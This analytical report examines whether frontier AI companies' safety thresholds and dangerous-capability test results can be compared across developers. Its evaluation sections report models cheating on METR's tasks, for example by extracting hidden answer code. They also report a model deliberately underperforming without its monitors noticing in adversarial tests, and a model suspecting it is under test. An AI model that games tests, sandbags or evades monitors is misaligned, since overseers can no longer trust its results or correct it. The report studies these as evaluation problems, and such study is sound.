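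Anthropic's AI research threshold changed three times in five months. In February, it referred to compressing two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity, and in July it added the rule about constant or slowing progress. The entry-level automation threshold has no direct successor.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" its critical capability levels to identify the most serious threats, and it added the tracked levels in April 2026. It also changed what a level requires. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the update, the company raised its security standard for misuse risks by adding protections, including against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

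OpenAI's levels may change again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after Astra neared the Critical cyber threshold. OpenAI wrote in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, which should in principle help readers follow changes like these. However, the requirement would have covered few of them, because it doesn't extend to Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies. Anthropic publishes a thorough changelog but could stop without violating the requirement. The requirement also applies only when a developer "materially" modifies its framework, so a company that regards an edit as a clarification could conclude that it doesn't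 have to justify it.

Even a full justification needn't tell an official which of the company's earlier models would have crossed the new line.

### Forecasts of different events

If several signatories of the EU code forecast that they would cross their next biological tier in 2027, this would not necessarily mean that the industry as a whole would become more dangerous that year, because each company's forecast refers to its own threshold.

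Suppose Alder and Birch have equally capable models, both at 50 points on a common scale of danger and gaining 10 points every six months. Alder's next tier starts at 60 points and Birch's at 80, so Alder forecasts that it will reach its next tier in 6 months and Birch in 18. Alder seems a year ahead to someone who sees only the dates.

Six months later, Alder reaches 60, sets its next tier at 90 and forecasts that it will cross that tier in another 18 months. Its models are improving at the same rate as before, but the change in its forecast from 6 months away to 18 looks like a slowdown. If an official averaged the two companies' forecast dates at either point, the resulting date would not correspond to any particular event.

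Forecasts about AI research are also hard to compare because the thresholds can be crossed at different stages. Anthropic can consider its threshold crossed when it *expects* progress to double, possibly before the doubling happens, whereas Google's acceleration level requires the speed-up to have happened already. If both companies forecast 2028, Anthropic might mean the year it comes to expect the doubling, and Google the year the speed-up has happened.

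The forecasts do show how soon each company thinks it will need new safeguards, which an official can use to plan inspections.

### Do different companies need different thresholds?

The best argument for the current variety of thresholds is that the same ability can be more dangerous in one product than in another. If a company lets anyone download a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the company can't withdraw the model afterwards. A company that offers its model only through its own website can monitor users and block them. The Frontier Model Forum reported that Meta's 2025 framework took this into account by assigning risk levels according to whether Meta planned a closed, limited or open release.

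This is a good reason for companies to have different release rules, but a much weaker reason for them to define dangerous abilities differently. The Forum distinguishes two kinds of threshold. One identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company added no safeguards, and the other determines whether the company can release the model safely once it has them. Whether a model can teach a science graduate to make a pathogen doesn't depend on how the company plans to sell it. Google already separates the two questions by first assessing whether a model has reached a level and then considering the scale of the planned release when it judges the remaining risk. Companies could share definitions of the first kind of threshold and still make their own decisions about the second.

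Company-specific thresholds are easier to justify for AI research. The danger comes largely from models helping to build their successors inside the company, so it is reasonable for Google to ask whether a model could do the work of Google's teams. A regulator can use that threshold to check on Google, but would need another measure to compare Google with Anthropic.

Another defence is that nobody yet knows where the lines should be. Anthropic acknowledges that its AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a regulator had copied the February 2026 wording into an industry-wide rule, it would have adopted a sentence that Anthropic had to clarify within six weeks. This is a strong argument against fixing thresholds permanently, but it doesn't explain why companies couldn't agree on a baseline year, since both 2021 and 2023 are already in use.

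Some of the companies themselves want more uniformity. Anthropic writes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and that ideally third parties would decide which safety arguments are adequate. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed common capability limits for the industry in December 2026, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and other evaluations.

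A shared scale like this would let officials see how far apart two companies' thresholds were, but perplexity isn't ready to serve as one. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture models' gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

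## Can the test results be compared?

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, adopted the same threshold for cyber offence. Each would still use tests it chose and ran itself to show whether its model had reached the threshold. If Alder reported a score of 70% and Birch 40%, an official couldn't conclude that Alder's model was better at hacking. The gap might come from the models, the tests, or how the companies ran them.

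### One model, two scores

ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes AI tests, has measured how much the last of these can matter. Its test ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. The test doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but the same problem arises in any test where a model works through many steps.

A model takes such a test inside a harness, the software that shows it each new state of the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves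 hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. The gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points depending on the effort setting, so an official who had only one score couldn't estimate the other by adding a fixed correction.

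Press coverage has mixed up such figures. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score, however, came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is still far ahead on a fair comparison, but part of the reported jump came from the change of harness. OpenAI had already shown the size of this effect with Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

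ARC Prize regards both scores as valid for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, and the Provider Adapter harness is better for finding out what a model can do when its developer sets it up well. The EU code calls mainly for the second kind of measurement, because it requires companies to work at least as hard as likely attackers to bring out a model's abilities. If two companies both followed that rule, each would use the harness that suited its own model best, so their results would be good evidence of how dangerous each model is but poor evidence of which is more capable.

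### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The evaluation organisation METR expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It gives the model over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. The model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the model itself works.

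In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

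- If they were failures, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discarded them, it was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they were successes, it was over 270 hours.

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Sol's rank against competitors also depends on which figure is used. Transformer put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos based on the 11.3-hour figure, but at 71 hours Sol could be ahead of both.

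METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Two companies could therefore use the same tasks and the same rule for counting cheating and still get different results because one wrote stricter instructions. METR based its conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art partly on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

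### Other choices that change a score

Companies often write their own tests and keep the questions private so that the answers don't end up in a model's training data. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. These figures can be used to compare Anthropic's models with each other, but not with OpenAI's unless somebody runs the same test on those too.

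Even when companies use the same questions, they may ask for the answers in different ways. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks models to find out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines how OpenAI used it. OpenAI asked for a single correct option, and its models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio asked the models to identify every correct option, which is harder, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no better than o1 at this work.

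The time, money and number of attempts that a company allows also affect its results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. If a company allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them works, the chance of recording a success rises to 89% (1 − 0.8^10). Allowing one attempt or ten can each be valid, because some attackers can try only once and others can try many times.

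Scores also need a point of comparison, which reports don't always provide. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its biology scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. Their comparison was also imperfect, because the experts had taken a harder version of the VCT than Gemini had.

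Safeguards can reduce a model's test score to zero without changing its underlying abilities. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a variant of the model without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on a test of whether an AI agent can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request. A low score might therefore mean either that the model lacks an ability or that its safeguards work, and a regulator would respond differently to each.

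SecureBio tries to separate refusals from wrong answers by leaving refused questions out of the calculation. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 of the other 40 right, its raw score is 24% and its "refusal-corrected" score is 60%. This helps, but the corrected score is too generous if the refused questions were the hardest. When SecureBio compared an unreleased model with others on two biology tests, only Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 had higher refusal-corrected scores than the unreleased model, and they had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions.

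Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. Help Net Security reports that, among recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 most often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which Astra deliberately underperformed without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had set out to make the model evade the monitors, so this isn't evidence that Astra hides its abilities in ordinary tests, but it does mean evaluators can't fully rely on those monitors to rule that out.

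### One evaluator, two companies' models

Many of these differences disappear when one organisation runs the same test on several companies' models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is well placed to do this because it has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attacker already has a foothold, the network is small, and nobody is defending it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

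The numbers are too small to support the conclusion that Anthropic's model was twice as good at this kind of attack. If the two models were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the split would be at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time (in 62,120 of the 167,960 ways to choose which nine attempts succeed). This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually want a result below 5% before they claim a difference.

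If the models' true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need nearly 50 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That could be expensive, because AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) per attempt.

Ten attempts can still reveal larger differences. If one model had succeeded six times and the other never, a gap that large would occur between equally capable models only about 1% of the time. A regulator could use a test of this size to separate the leading models from those far behind, without trying to rank the leaders.

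Other AISI results support this caution. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had previously recorded 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5. On AISI's shorter expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% and an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, which reverses the order. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that both models completed an average of about 22 of the 32 steps when they could use 100 million tokens.

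Testing every model under the same conditions can still disadvantage some of them. AISI limits each attempt at its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, and has found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones. The limit therefore probably makes the newest models look closer to their predecessors than they are.

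SecureBio has made the same kind of comparison for virology that AISI has made for hacking. It tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and they scored about 59% to 62% on the VCT, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Its chart places them alongside Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. This suggests the two companies' models are about equally good at troubleshooting virology experiments, which would be hard to establish from the companies' own reports.

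Companies are less able to make such comparisons, although they readily compare models for commercial purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new model with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on several tests of professional work. But Fable blocks most biology research tasks, and Anthropic sends those requests to a different model, Claude Opus 5. If OpenAI put dangerous biology questions to Fable, it would mostly be testing Anthropic's safeguards and Opus 5. To measure the underlying model, an evaluator needs a version without the safeguards, which only the developer can provide.

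Developers have some power over what evaluators can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Why a series of scores breaks

To follow a trend, a regulator would need to use the same test for years, but tests now become too easy within months. When a model gets nearly everything right, the test can no longer distinguish it from a better one. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite, even with the token limit. The suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. AISI therefore doesn't know the limits of either model's abilities.

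An evaluator can add harder tasks, but then the old and new results are no longer directly comparable. METR did this in January 2026, when it replaced its task suite with *Time Horizon 1.1*. It had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 137 minutes in August 2025, but on the new suite the estimate was 214 minutes. Comparing the old figure for GPT-5 with the new figure for a later model would therefore overstate the progress between them.

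In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, as it explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Suppose an official recorded a horizon of 10 hours for a model before the correction, and the corrected figure was 8 hours. If the next model had a horizon of 12 hours under the corrected method, the official's records would show an improvement of 20%, when the real one was 50%. METR can avoid this problem by recalculating its old results, but a regulator that holds only the published totals can't.

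Developers' own tests change for similar reasons. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from its tests of how safely models respond to difficult requests with those in earlier cards, because the policies, graders and data have changed. OpenAI's comparison figures for older models may also come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI has retired two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models had saturated them.

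These problems may affect rates of change less than individual scores. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. The similar pace across the two organisations' different tasks is better evidence of rapid progress than either organisation's measured task length alone. But AISI's estimate had been 8 months in November 2025, and the newest models have since outpaced the February trend.

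Another way to keep a series going is to combine many tests, so that it can continue when one becomes too easy. The research organisation Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models from different companies on one scale. The best score rose from about 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A regulator could use the index to see which companies are near the frontier and how fast the frontier is moving.

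The index is much less useful for tracking a specific danger. If a company removed virology papers from its training data, its model might become much less useful to someone making a weapon while its index score hardly changed. General and biological ability don't always improve together. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on several tests of professional work, but SecureBio found mixed results in biology. The new model scored about three points higher on the VCT but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. The index also doesn't measure a model's safeguards, and a point on its scale doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm.

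Safety levels have a related weakness. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes Anthropic's levels as a way of measuring the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. She asks whether such a measure is reliable, meaning that different evaluators would reach the same result, and whether it is valid, meaning that it reflects the risk itself. Common tests can improve reliability, but two evaluators could agree on a model's score in an undefended practice network and still learn little about what it could do against a well-defended hospital.

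### Two biology sections side by side

The biology sections of recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show how much of this an outsider has to deal with. The OpenAI tests below come from its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026), which covers a model for life-science research. The Anthropic tests come from its 2026 cards for Mythos Preview, summarised in *RSP Evaluations*, and for Mythos 5.2, which it released in November.

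| What the test covers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Multimodal virology (VCT) | Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting |
| Other laboratory work | Long-form virology tasks | ProtocolQA Open-Ended; TroubleshootingBench |
| Designing or predicting biological sequences and functions | DNA synthesis screening; sequence-to-function modelling | Four tests, on viral capsids, a human protein, coronavirus cell entry, and phages |
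| What people can do with the model's help | Virology uplift trial; expert-team exercise | No such heading |

The two companies share only one recognisable test. OpenAI's virology test is almost certainly a version of the VCT, since OpenAI used one in its earlier reports and describes the new test in similar terms. *Biological weapons development*, a page on the score-tracking site TakeoverBench, quotes an Anthropic card as saying that major laboratories share the VCT through the Frontier Model Forum.

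Even this test may differ slightly between companies. Mythos Preview scored 57.4% against an expert baseline of 22.1%, while SecureBio's baseline for its full set of questions is 21.6%. The small difference suggests that the two baselines come from different selections of questions. This hardly matters when a model scores more than twice as high as the experts, but it would matter to an official trying to rank two models a few points apart.

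There is no obvious way to convert scores between the two companies' other tests. Both companies test laboratory skills, but you can't predict a model's score on OpenAI's ProtocolQA from its score on Anthropic's long-form tasks. Their sequence tests cover different biological systems.

Anthropic also reports how people perform when working with its models, which has no counterpart among OpenAI's headings. In its virology uplift trial, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. For Mythos 5.2, it asked teams of experts to work on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report has scored above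 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Regulators want to know how much a model helps real people, and these trials measure that more directly than a quiz does. But they are harder for another company to repeat, because the result depends on whom the company recruits, how much time they get and how the graders judge their work. A second company could run a trial of the same name with more skilled participants and find a smaller benefit from an equally capable model.

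Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but he wants the company to state what result would have triggered it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 has a similar gap. It justifies not applying CB-2 by saying that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. This argument is reasonable, but readers need the earlier card to evaluate it, and it doesn't help them compare Opus 5.5 with OpenAI's models.

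OpenAI connects tests to thresholds more visibly. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the tests for its High and Critical biological levels. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. OpenAI rated the model High, and Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. The two companies therefore reached broadly similar conclusions about their models, mostly from different tests.

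### What better reporting would allow

Outside researchers have proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025). Its checklist has 28 criteria, including the number and format of the questions, how the company graded the answers, the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how many times the company ran the test, and how well humans performed. SecureBio reviews its own assessments against a separate standard for independent evaluators, AEF-1.

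Reed and colleagues, who all helped to create STREAM, used it to grade three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Sixteen of the criteria were met, in part or in full, by at least one report, but the best results for a single test were 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

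The reports also left out different things. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the VCT but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. All three missed the same seven criteria. None included an example question, fully explained how the company drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions.

The study has limits. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and current cards may be better. The grading required judgement, although two researchers graded most tests independently and the companies could object to the results. The study also excluded trials with human participants, which are now an important part of Anthropic's evidence.

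STREAM would show how tests differ, but it wouldn't remove the differences. If OpenAI and Anthropic met all 28 criteria, a reader would know how ProtocolQA differs from Anthropic's long-form tasks but still couldn't convert one score into the other. For the VCT, which both companies use, the same information might explain most of a gap between their scores.

An expert at the AI Office would have more information than these readers had. A Model Report describes each test and includes at least five random samples from it, so the expert could tell whether the model had to pick one option or all the correct ones, which harness it used and how many tokens it could spend. The samples might also show the model cheating.

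The expert couldn't recalculate the score under another company's rules without the results of every attempt. METR could produce three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, each counting the cheating differently, only because it had the full record. Five samples from a test with hundreds of attempts wouldn't be enough, so the AI Office would have to request the rest. If the companies used different harnesses, somebody would have to run the model again, because even the full record contains only what the model did in the harness the company chose.

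## What have side-by-side comparisons shown so far?

Researchers have compared developers, mostly using public documents. Some checked which elements each company's framework contains, and others graded how thoroughly the company describes them. Very few have tried to compare how dangerous the companies' models are.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management. It had rated companies' frameworks on 65 criteria by July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in full and gives results for twelve companies.

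The criteria adapt established practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and the researchers describe them as an aspirational benchmark. They fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

| Group | What graders look for | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds risks and works out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
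| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts, and how it turns that into thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who advises and who checks | 20% | 75% |

On each criterion, a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. It gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may consider" it. The researchers publish the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores (12 companies × 65 criteria), so readers can see the basis for each one.

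Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion. It averages 54% across the four groups, three times the median. The researchers suggest that companies score poorly for different reasons in different groups. In governance, companies could do most of what the criteria require by adopting practices their competitors already use. In risk analysis, even the best practices combined reach only 39%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods.

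The 54% may be harder to reach than it looks. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The researchers point out that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

None of the twelve companies states the most risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity, a gap that matters particularly to a regulator who wants to compare levels of risk. Some quantify only severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's 2025 framework set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company says how likely such harm would have to be for it to stop a release.

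### How much depends on the graders

One researcher scored three of the groups and a second scored governance. Two others then reviewed every score, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable graders might differ on, for example, whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, but their account of the method includes no figure for how often two graders working separately would choose the same score. The reviewers started from existing scores, so they were checking whether each score was defensible, which is easier than arriving at it independently.

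This uncertainty could change which company ranks first. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising OpenAI's score from 25% to 50% on three of them would add about 1.2 points (3 × 25 ÷ 65) to its total and put it ahead. The weights vary, so this is only an approximation.

The ranking also depends on which groups are included. Anthropic scored 49% for governance and OpenAI 35%. Without that group, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at about 23%. Governance probably belongs in any assessment, but risk management doesn't require it to count for exactly a quarter.

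SaferAI also helped G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. The researchers disclose this, and G42's firm commitments, such as yearly external audits, are public. Still, a company that SaferAI advised could be expected to do well on SaferAI's criteria.

The scores can be useful despite these problems. A different team would probably still have put Cohere, with 8%, below Anthropic. A regulator could use the ratings to find companies with very thin frameworks, or to see which company has the most detailed provision on a given subject, without relying on the order of companies a few points apart.

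### Counting elements

The December 2025 edition of METR's survey covers the same twelve companies but doesn't grade them. It lists which policies contain each of nine elements and quotes the relevant passages, sometimes alongside the corresponding provisions of the EU code and SB 53. An official can use it to find, for example, that Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds as METR defines them.

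Comparing METR's counts with the SaferAI grades for similar subjects shows how much a count leaves out.

| Element | Policies that contain it, of 12 | What the graders found |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Scores for security measures ranged from 0% to 74% |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | Five companies scored 0% for justifying their methods |
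| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Seven companies scored 10% or less for committing to a regular schedule |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No company scored above 50% |
| Accountability | 12 | Seven companies scored 0% for internal audit |

The two exercises fit together well on elicitation, since METR counts seven policies that cover it and the graders gave five companies 0%. They differ on security for model weights. METR counts xAI's policy among the eleven that cover it, while the graders gave xAI 0% because it said only that it had "appropriate" security standards. Both judgments are reasonable, because xAI mentions security but gives no detail.

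Even counting the companies with conditions for halting development requires some interpretation. METR doesn't include xAI, but the graders gave xAI 50% on a similar criterion, the joint highest score, because the company said it might temporarily shut down a system that posed a serious enough risk. The graders evidently treated shutting down a system as relevant to halting development, and METR didn't.

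Counting provisions can help check legal compliance, such as whether a framework covers each of SB 53's ten subjects, but it can't show whether one company's commitment is stronger than another's. All twelve policies have provisions on accountability, but the graders' governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%.

### An index that also looks at conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Its 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, include whistleblowing policies, military work, companies' responses to harmful incidents and results on public safety benchmarks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The companies include the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and the French company Mistral.

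Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C came from general agreement or from a B and a D. Some of the published comments show disagreement. For example, some reviewers found little evidence to assess on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. A company that disclosed little could therefore score slightly better or worse depending on who graded it.

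A company can also get credit in the index without having published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published several versions of a framework, got a D.

The index covers only selected models, so its findings may not hold for a company's other models. For example, it reports that no company ran human uplift trials on the selected flagship models, but Anthropic ran one with Mythos Preview, which was not among them.

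### Do the rankings agree?

Both SaferAI's study and the index cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Company | Grading study, overall | Index, safety frameworks | Index, overall | Grading study, governance | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C | 35% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | 15% | D+ |
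| xAI | 16% | D | F | 16% | F |

The overall order is the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. If the two orders were random, they would match this closely only about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). But they aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. The institute also drew on AI Lab Watch, a third scorecard, for part of another domain. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three teams had worked independently.

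Stelling and colleagues attribute the different results for Google DeepMind and Meta to what each assessment covers. They graded only the commitments in the companies' frameworks. Meta's framework described its risk scenarios and its monitoring of released models more explicitly, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other assessments also count published safety research and model cards. One of these, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

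The two exercises also used different versions of some documents. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, while the index covers the February 2026 rewrite. A company could rank differently in the two because its framework had changed.

The governance columns agree on Anthropic and OpenAI but put the other three companies in opposite orders. In SaferAI's study, xAI is slightly ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind, while in the index it is last of the three with an F. The study's governance group covers decision-making, audits, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The index's domain covers only a company's legal structure and three indicators on whistleblowing. xAI did well in the study for promising to protect whistleblowers, but that is only one of many governance criteria there. The reversal rests on a four-point gap in the study, so it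 shouldn't count for much, but it does show that assessments with nearly the same heading can measure different things, just as companies' similarly named risk categories can.

### Following the grades over time

SaferAI promises to keep its method fixed so that readers can follow changes, and has used it to compare successive frameworks from the same company. When Google DeepMind "sharpened" its capability levels in version 3.0 of its framework, in September 2025, SaferAI's graders lowered the company's scores for them. The previous version had given doubled progress, relative to 2020 to 2024, as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research. The new version referred only to "historical rates" and merged two cyber thresholds into one.

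xAI's score fell on several criteria between February and August 2025, largely because "would" became "may". The company had promised in February to let outside testers try to break its safeguards, and the August version dropped that promise.

These comparisons work because the graders applied the same criteria to two texts. The researchers acknowledge that the comparisons don't show whether the companies' behaviour changed, since a company could simplify its public document while improving its internal procedures. SaferAI's earliest ratings, from 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents and not only its framework, so they are not directly comparable with the later ones.

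The new edition of the index keeps 35 indicators from the previous one and adds two, on safety incidents and military use. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. It got an F in the domain that contains both new indicators, where reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. For the first time, xAI also declined to answer the institute's survey. Worse conduct, the added indicators and the missing answers could each explain part of its fall, and the overall grade doesn't separate them.

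### Asking every company the same questions

The survey is a small test of what a common questionnaire can do. In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent 35 questions to all nine companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Some questions covered information that companies often leave out of their published documents, such as whether outside evaluators have financial ties to the developer.

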